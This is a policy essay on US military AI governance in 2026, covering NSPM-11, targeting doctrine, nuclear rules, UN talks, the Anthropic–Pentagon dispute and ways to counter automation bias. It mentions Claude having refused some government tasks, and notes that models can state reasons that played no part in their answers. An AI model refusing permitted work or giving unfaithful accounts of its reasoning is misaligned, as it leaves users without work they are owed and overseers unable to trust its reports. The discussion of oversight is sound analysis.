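On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. It also includes contract terms to stop suppliers from disabling AI that the armed forces depend on.

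The memorandum gives little detail about what the new directive should contain. The directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strike that goes ahead after a countdown unless somebody cancels it could meet that definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in criticising America's competitors for having little regard for it.

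The memorandum also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework with one of the few American rules aimed directly at advice. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw the estimates and took responsibility for them. In the orchard, the rule would have covered the program that counts the people in the nearest houses. Trump's memorandum does not require an equivalent rule, but he ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so such a rule may exist or be on its way.

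The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to American policy.

Some legislators thought 90 days was too short. In a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. He also asked how the new directive would protect American troops from wrong recommendations by decision-support software. The 2023 text does not address this. CSIS's proposal to treat software that selects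 targets as a weapon would close this gap, but it would also send many more products through a review designed for missiles and drones.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* recommends that Congress write the revised rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. A law would be harder for a later defence secretary to relax quietly. But it could make a vague standard permanent, so legislators would do well to read the new wording first.

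### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to attack, covers advice as well as action. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without telling the public. The revision is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, so most of what outsiders know about the new version comes from the Bloomberg report in NDTV.

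A new chapter on the future of targeting says that in today's systems a human in the loop initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Actions" could mean steps such as moving a camera to start a search or putting a truck on a list for an officer to consider, which is roughly what the Pentagon has already announced for its network of AI agents. It could also mean starting an attack while a person watches, in which case the human would be on the loop and AI would no longer be limited to advice. The published quotations fit both readings, although the reference to completely autonomous systems makes the second hard to dismiss.

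Even if a doctrine manual predicts weapons that select and engage targets alone, such a weapon would still have to go through the directive's review before it could be fielded. But the manual will probably influence what forces buy and how they train, and the Army's automatic default for Patriot shows why that influence matters.

The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Taken literally, this covers only reliance on AI that nobody is overseeing, but in the experiments, the people who relied too much on machines were the ones overseeing them. An appendix comes closer to addressing this problem when it states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It also makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. This establishes who answers for a strike,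 but a commander can be responsible for many strikes without having looked at any of them.

Another passage recommends using AI to compare data from several platforms to confirm that it is true. This could catch many mistakes if the platforms gathered their data independently. If two systems copied the same old database entry, as could happen with a site like the school in Minab, their agreement would increase confidence in the entry without providing any further evidence that it was correct. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps. This would be more useful because a map publisher has no connection to the military database.

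According to the doctrine, AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine contains none. New guidelines would also need enforcing. Congressional auditors found that some AI projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's existing ones, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

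### The Senate's defence bill

Congress came close to making the directive's vague standard more specific. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails.

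All these requirements can be met with a human on the loop, so nobody would have to approve a strike before it happened. The committee wanted to regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, and the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Its record-keeping rules could do more where machines only advise. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near-miss reports would show what happened when somebody noticed a mistake in time, and perhaps how often somebody did. If the records also included the targets that officers rejected, they could supply much of what is missing from accounts of the wars in Gaza and Iran.

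The bill would also require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt to them. This test is sensible because opponents will try to fool the software, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

By early December the provisions had not become law. The Senate needed 60 votes to take up the bill on 14 July and got 50, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. Staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that they were still negotiating after Thanksgiving. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The AI rules might well return, though, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who is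 in line to chair the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill from which the committee took most of the rules' text.

Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would give autonomous weapons a four-star advocate inside the Pentagon, but the plans reported so far include no new rule on who must approve a strike.

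### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons than on any other use of force. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

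The allied promise is broader than the Lima statement. "Informing" a decision includes collecting and interpreting the satellite and radar data a president uses to judge whether an attack is under way, so the three allies promised human involvement in the advice as well as the launch. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. If software mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles and a president ordered a nuclear strike as a result, the order would still comply with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

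In June 2026 Trump cancelled the framework that had forbidden American agencies to remove the human from the loop in nuclear decisions. But Congress had already declared in the defence law for 2025 that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes "positive human actions". The Senate committee's bill would go further and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

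Agreement was easier on nuclear weapons for several reasons. Leaders of nuclear states already kept the launch decision to themselves and had no wish to share it with a machine or a general, so the promise required little change. Automating a decision they may never face would also save them no work, whereas an army that must approve a thousand targets a day could save a great deal. Submarines that can survive a first strike reduce the need to respond within minutes. And each side would suffer if the other's machine made a mistake, which is less obviously true when a drone hits the wrong truck.

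A state has a stronger motive to automate nuclear retaliation if it fears that its leaders would not survive a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. Russia inherited the system and, as of 2024, had not matched the promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials called on Russia and China that year to do so.

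None of these promises settles how far AI may shape what early-warning officers see. Better software could reduce false alarms, but it could also make the remaining ones more convincing. Suppose that a warning system raises a false alarm once in ten years, that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and that the system would always detect it. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one. If AI cut the false alarms to one a century, there would still be about ten for each real one, so any given alarm would probably be false. But the officers on duty might never have seen a false alarm, and might find it harder than Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 to believe that the machine was wrong. If leaders became more than ten times as likely to act on an alarm, the danger of mistaken retaliation would rise.

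### The UN weapons convention

States have discussed other weapons since 2017 in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a list of principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. This principle allows almost any division of work between people and software.

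The group's more specific negotiating drafts of 2024 and 2025 cover weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. States would have to ban autonomous weapons that they cannot use within the law of war, and keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. A commander could exercise that control by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the duration. In the launcher hunt, an officer might release a weapon over one empty valley for an hour to attack only vehicles that are firing rockets, without approving any individual strike.

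The drafts also include a clause under which states would act to reduce automation bias among the people who operate these weapons. An operator supervising a weapon may trust it too much and fail to stop it. The clause would be at least as useful in a targeting cell where officers read recommendations all day, but the drafts do not cover software that leaves the attack to a person.

The experts' mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can stop the conference from turning a draft into a treaty. That has made the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, attractive to states that want binding rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but it would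 not bind the states that stayed out, possibly including those with the most advanced weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has described lethal autonomous weapons as "morally repugnant" and called for a ban, according to NDTV.

### China and Russia

China says it supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it listed the features that make one unacceptable: it is lethal, it works without human intervention for its entire mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and its learning goes beyond what people expected. China treats weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

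Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that hunts for trucks on its own, avoids villages and has a working off switch would fall outside the ban. So would the strike with an eight-second countdown, because a person could cancel it. So although China's position sounds stricter than America's, which bans nothing, it may restrict very little in practice.

Russia argues that the existing law of war is enough and opposes a new treaty. It accepts that people should keep control of weapons but wants each state to choose how. It objects that "meaningful human control" is a political slogan without a clear legal meaning.

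The American and Russian positions are similar because both let each state decide how much human judgment is enough. The Pentagon has at least published a review process that outsiders can try to hold it to. The official positions of all three powers in the weapons talks offer little guidance on machine advice, because the talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention.

### Texts that cover advice

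The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems that give advice. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. They also promise that senior officials will oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and that people will be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off.

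The declaration has no legal force and does not require a person to approve each strike. Its promise to train people addresses the right problem, but training can't give an officer the time or authority to refuse. An early version included the allies' nuclear promise, but the final one left it out.

Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and similar texts for relying on abstract talk of "responsibility", which may obscure duties that states already have. The objection has some force, because the legal duty to verify targets is stricter than a promise to exercise appropriate care. But the law does not mention automation bias, and officers who trust a machine that seems reliable can break a legal duty without noticing.

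In June 2026 states met in Geneva for informal UN exchanges on military AI, held under a General Assembly resolution. Unlike the weapons talks, these exchanges covered software that only advises. They were open to campaigners and other outsiders but could not produce binding rules. Russia had voted against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2024.

In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch asked states to be open about AI's role in their use of force and to explain in their military doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians. It also called for common testing practices. It argues that an attacker who does not know how a system behaves cannot foresee an attack's effects, which the law requires, and that tests with data from one war may reveal little about how the system will perform in another. Maven's early trouble in Ukraine supports this argument.

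States could act on some of this without a new treaty. Additional Protocol I already obliges its members to review whether new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare" are lawful before using them. A government could treat software that recommends targets as one of these and refuse to field it until it has been reviewed. The reviewers could test how often the software mislabels targets and whether it shows an officer the evidence behind each label. They could not know in advance how many recommendations that officer would face when the workload is heavy, so the government would also need a rule for the people who run the targeting cell.

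## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American policy does not require a person to approve each strike, so a supplier that wants such a limit has to write it into a contract. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Because the dispute went to court, many of the emails, memos and meeting notes behind it are on record.

### From contract to blacklist

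The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early history, most of which is undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon saw no danger in this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

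That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the armed forces and their contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which must have left Michael little room to compromise.

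Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the Pentagon does not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

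At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had replaced it. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and US forces were using Claude through Maven.

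### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A statute on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
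| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the designation | 8 April: the judges let it stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The Pentagon was punishing a critic | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would alter Claude |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on a national security system, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon no longer trusted a company that criticised it in the press. Yet the Pentagon had kept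 negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told the company "we are very close here", although officials would not normally treat a company they suspected of sabotage this way.

In the appeals court in Washington, by contrast, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more and block work the Pentagon considered authorised. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push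 updates to it. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply chain risk, since a supplier that announces its restrictions before the sale lets the buyer choose another. The majority's worry is harder to dismiss when the buyer already depends on the product. Neither court decided whether it would be safe or wise to let Claude control a weapon.

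The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and forbidding contractors to use it in department work, while other agencies remain free to use it. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete for classified work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not answered. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the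 full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limit

Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and wrote that even fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. But he objected that today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets without any human involvement. In a January email, he told Michael that the proposed limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations.

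This is a good reason to listen to a supplier. The developer has tested the model for months and seen failures that a general who has read only the model's tidy summaries may never have seen. Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he says it did not accept.

But if the models improve, someone has to decide when they are reliable enough. Under the terms Anthropic wanted, that would have been Anthropic, which could make money by saying yes but could also lose its reputation for caution. An independent test with a pass mark agreed in advance would have been better than relying on either side's judgment.

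The Pentagon's best argument is about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company for judging a war badly. The Pentagon also buys from many suppliers. If each set its own limits on force, an officer would need to know which company's model each system used before he knew what he was allowed to do.

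Contract terms also have to cover situations their drafters did not foresee. Suppose sixty drones are approaching a base, and the only software that can assign guns to them fast enough runs on Claude. The commander should not have to wonder whether Anthropic's lawyers would count this use as lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic concedes much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company has never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company claimed the right not to sell its product for a particular purpose. A seller and a buyer who can't agree ordinarily part ways, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason to accept that offer, but a much weaker reason to stop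 other companies from using Claude in their defence work.

The appeal to elected government also has a gap. Outside nuclear weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a contract clause that permits all lawful uses leaves the Pentagon largely free to set its own limit. That is a good argument for Congress to set a limit, though it does not follow that a company should set one in the meantime.

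The two sides describe the disputed terms differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court found that only the restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance were still in dispute when the talks collapsed. Michael may have meant the earlier terms or the commercial ones. A ban on battlefield management would have covered a lot of machine advice, but the limit Anthropic insisted on covered almost none.

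### The terms other suppliers face

Hegseth's January order requires laboratories that sign new contracts to provide AI services to the Pentagon to accept any lawful use. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Trump's post, and Amodei says that even OpenAI later described the announcement as confusing. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that their managers had been easier to deal with, but some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

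A supplier that accepts such a clause might still add a sentence about human control. But if that sentence only requires what law and Pentagon policy already require, it will permit whatever they permit once they are revised.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, makes it riskier for suppliers to ask for more. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), contracts must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. As far as the law allows, defence and intelligence agencies must also end their contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

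Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which goes slightly beyond the quoted words. A company that asks for a limit during negotiations, but cannot switch anything off, does not obviously break a rule against disabling systems. But the memorandum allows the government to terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, and after what happened to Anthropic, few companies will want to test how officials interpret the rule.

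All this makes it hard for one supplier to limit what an army does. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", so Anthropic's restriction no longer limits anything the Pentagon does. Other companies' models are taking over the work on terms without such a restriction. The refusal still inconvenienced the Pentagon, which needed more than six months to move its classified work. If several leading laboratories had insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting it and using weaker models.

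### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Even while the contract was in force, Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. For the commercial version of Claude, the company trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards only give each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and they can't block anything. The California court found that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit, that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it, and that the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

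If a unit had connected Claude to an armed drone and let Claude pick targets on its own, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, a whistleblower or a partner company such as Palantir. It could then have complained, sued or ended the contract. These are real deterrents for a large department with its own lawyers, but they work slowly, and secrecy would make a breach hard to prove.

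Training is the safeguard most likely to keep working on a network the developer can't see, because its effects are part of the model. In principle Anthropic could train Claude to refuse to control a weapon, but a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. If software sends Claude a request to rank twelve vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers, an officer may study the ranking for an hour, or another program may send the first entry straight to a missile battery. The request could be identical in both cases. If Claude refused all such requests, it would also refuse to give advice, which Anthropic wanted to allow.

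In California, Anthropic's inability to interfere with Claude once the Pentagon was running it helped the company's case. In Washington, the majority counted the company's ability to train restrictions into Claude as a point against it. A supplier that can enforce its limit may therefore look like a supply chain risk, but without that ability it has to rely on the customer's promise.

### Human presence as the safeguard

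Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic's limit may therefore have been narrower than a rule that AI may only advise. Such a rule would forbid a strike that goes ahead after a countdown unless an officer cancels it, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Anthropic's limit would allow the strike because a person can still step in.

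The definition clearly does not restrict target lists. Claude could sift the intelligence, pick out the truck in the orchard and help put it near the top of a list, as long as a person ordered the strike. Villar grants that Anthropic's red line may be ethically valuable, but objects that it makes human authorisation of the attack look like the central safeguard. She thinks international debate has focused too much on human control (whether somebody can step in) and too little on human judgment (whether that person can work out if the target is lawful).

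She also argues that the line can do harm. The public accepts a war more readily if it believes that soldiers take due care to spare civilians, and people read a human signature as a sign of such care whether or not anyone took it. In her view, advisory systems gain unearned legitimacy because people compare them with killer robots. The criticism applies to Anthropic's limit even if the company did not intend this effect. A reader who learns that an AI company has refused to build autonomous weapons may well conclude that somebody has dealt with the dangerous part of military AI.

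Defenders of a partial limit can reply that it may still prevent the worst errors, which are the ones a machine repeats. Suppose a faulty update makes targeting software label all two hundred farm trucks in a district as launchers. Drones acting alone might attack most of them before anyone noticed. If an officer has to approve each attack and has only a one-in-ten chance of spotting the mistake each time, the officer will on average approve nine attacks before rejecting one, and can then stop the rest. So a reviewer who would do very badly in an experiment could still prevent more than nine-tenths of the damage.

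The calculation assumes that the officer gets a fresh chance to catch the mistake with each truck, and that one rejection makes someone check the others. If the screen never shows the evidence that would reveal the mistake, the officer cannot catch it and all two hundred attacks go ahead. The 20-second checks reported from Gaza might well have failed in this way. The reply therefore answers Villar only where reviewers can see the relevant evidence, and she says advisory systems don't show it to them.

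Anthropic's limit on weapons would also have permitted the mistaken strike on the school in Minab, whatever part Claude played, because a commander approved it. Amodei wrote in February that, to the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not held back the armed forces' use of its models. If he was right, the Pentagon was not yet using Claude for anything the limit forbade, and the limit allowed the target lists the Pentagon was about to use in Iran. This makes the Pentagon's reaction look out of proportion to what it stood to lose at the time, and means the limit had little effect on how American forces chose their targets.

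A stricter contract might allow Claude to rank targets only if the officers who review them can see the underlying images, or only if the force records which targets they reject. But such terms would give a software company a say in the daily work of a targeting cell. Amodei has said that operational decisions are not the company's business, and the Pentagon, which would not accept two broad exceptions, would probably not accept a supplier's rules for its staff.

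## Keeping human approval effective

An armed force that wants its officers to be able to refuse a machine's advice has to make the rules for its targeting cells itself, because a supplier can hardly write them into a contract. Most of the proposed measures are simple, but researchers have tried few of them on soldiers, and much of the evidence comes from students, doctors and members of the public.

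### Judging before seeing the advice

A cell could show the officer the bare video of the truck in the orchard and have the officer record "launcher", "not a launcher" or "can't tell" before revealing the software's answer. If the two answers differed, somebody would look again.

The West Point cadets worked in this order and followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea more directly in *To Trust or to Think*. They gave 199 people AI suggestions for making meals healthier. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants relied on wrong suggestions less than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so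 a force that adopted the method would probably have to make it mandatory.

If an officer needs two minutes to judge a video without the software's label, a thousand recommendations a day take 33 hours, or about four people working full shifts. The method fails if a hurried officer types "can't tell" every time. And if the queue contains only videos in which the software marked a launcher, the officer knows the software's answer before the label appears. The cell could mix in vehicles the software did not mark, so that the officer could not infer the answer. This might occasionally reveal a launcher the software had missed, but each extra vehicle would take another two minutes.

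People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it when the machine is right. It therefore seems better to hide only the machine's label and to show warnings, such as one about a clinic inside the blast radius, from the start.

### A second, independent source

An officer can also check the software against a source that does not use the same data. In Minab, an ordinary online map would have been enough. Looking at a map takes a minute, but sending another drone takes perhaps an hour, during which it can't watch anything else.

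The value of the check depends on how independent the other source is. Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations a day and a second source exposes 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If 50 of the errors come from an old database that the second source also uses, it exposes none of those 50 and 40 of the others, so 60 get through.

Wood and Rebera think it may sometimes be appropriate to give oversight to another machine, which does not get tired or distracted. But two models trained on the same pictures may well make the same mistake, such as taking an irrigation pipe for a rocket. A second officer should probably decide without hearing the first officer's verdict, since pairs of students in Skitka's study did no better than students flying alone.

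Armed forces already have a version of this in red teams, groups from outside the planning staff that look for flaws in a plan. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included red teams to help prevent mistaken identification of targets. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Army reopened a school for red teams and began its first course in August 2023, but later stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, has since explored options for training at the University at Albany. The inspector general checked whether commands had trained red teams but did not check whether the teams caught wrong targets, so even this established method has little published evidence that it works.

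### Uncertainty, missing data and explanations

Software can show its confidence level, how old its images are and what they don't cover, such as the orchard after the drone had left.

A confidence score is harder to use because it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten targets rated at 90 per cent are correctly identified. A force can check this only where it later learns what the targets were. Scores that were accurate in a valley full of launchers will also be too high in one with hardly any.

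Words such as "probable" cause trouble even without AI. The 2022 plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty, and the Joint Staff added standard terms to its doctrine manuals. The DoD Inspector General objected that doctrine is only advice, and that nobody had set how much confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required that. It may be right about the wording, but there is still no set threshold, so two commands could receive the same score from the same software and one could strike while the other kept looking.

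Explanations of an AI system's advice can increase misplaced trust, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. The risk arises when explanations are very technical, hard to follow or too simple, and it is greatest for less experienced people who know little about AI. Many designers hope that explanations will help officers spot bad advice, but they may make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate.

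In the case of the truck, for example, the screen might highlight the long shape under the tarpaulin and add "strong resemblance to known launchers". That may accurately describe what the classifier responded to, but irrigation pipe would produce the same highlight and sentence. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the officer can check, such as the radar track that supposedly ended in the orchard. Romeo and Conti similarly favour explanations that prompt people to verify the advice themselves.

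Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable records of the reasoning that AI models write out. They also suggest that it buy only systems whose written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. Faithfulness is hard to verify because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

Officers soon ignore warnings that appear on everything, even if each takes only seconds to read. If nine targets in ten carry the notice "imagery more than 30 days old", the notice doesn't help them decide which ones to look at again.

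### Minimum times and caps

A force could stop officers from approving a strike until a set time has passed, or limit how many recommendations each reviewer handles in a shift. No published trial seems to have tested either rule in a targeting cell. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the group that had to wait did so before seeing the suggestion, which gave them time to think for themselves. An officer who waits for an approve button to unlock has already seen the machine's recommendation, and may not use the delay to review it.

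A cap on how many recommendations each reviewer handles seems more promising because it removes the reason to hurry. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. Their argument is philosophical, but it fits the common experience of tiring after many decisions. Suppose each reviewer may handle 40 recommendations in a shift. If the system recommends 1,000 targets, five reviewers can review 200 of them, and the other 800 have to wait. A commander who wants more strikes then needs more reviewers, because working faster would not raise the cap.

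Caps on the number of recommendations a person can approve are easy to evade. Staff can put thirty buildings into one "recommendation", or declare an emergency every day to get around the cap. A cap also gives people time to check each recommendation but doesn't make them use it. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of several dozen targets would have stayed within most caps.

Neither rule suits missile defence, and a timer also doesn't suit a strike on a howitzer crew that is about to move. A force could have separate queues for urgent and planned strikes, as long as someone counts how many targets go into the urgent queue.

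### Training and the authority to refuse

Training on known failures teaches officers when a particular system goes wrong. They might learn, for example, that it misidentifies irrigation pipe as rockets or cannot detect that a database entry is out of date. This training is more specific than a lecture on automation bias, but the West Point results do not settle whether it works.

The DoD inspector general found that the Joint Special Operations Command had written its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. Other commands also had to develop much of their training themselves, although most had not carried out strikes recently and had less experienced staff. The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff send them sample materials. The Joint Staff said it already shared some, and the recommendation remained unresolved.

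Training takes days away from other duties but adds no time to each strike. However, it goes out of date. Kane and Chaudhry note that generative models change constantly, and that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a new model arrived every month and each needed half a day of training, an officer would spend six days a year on it. That is manageable, but somebody would first have to find each model's characteristic mistakes, and a month leaves little time for that. Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite failure, in which operators do not trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and work around it.

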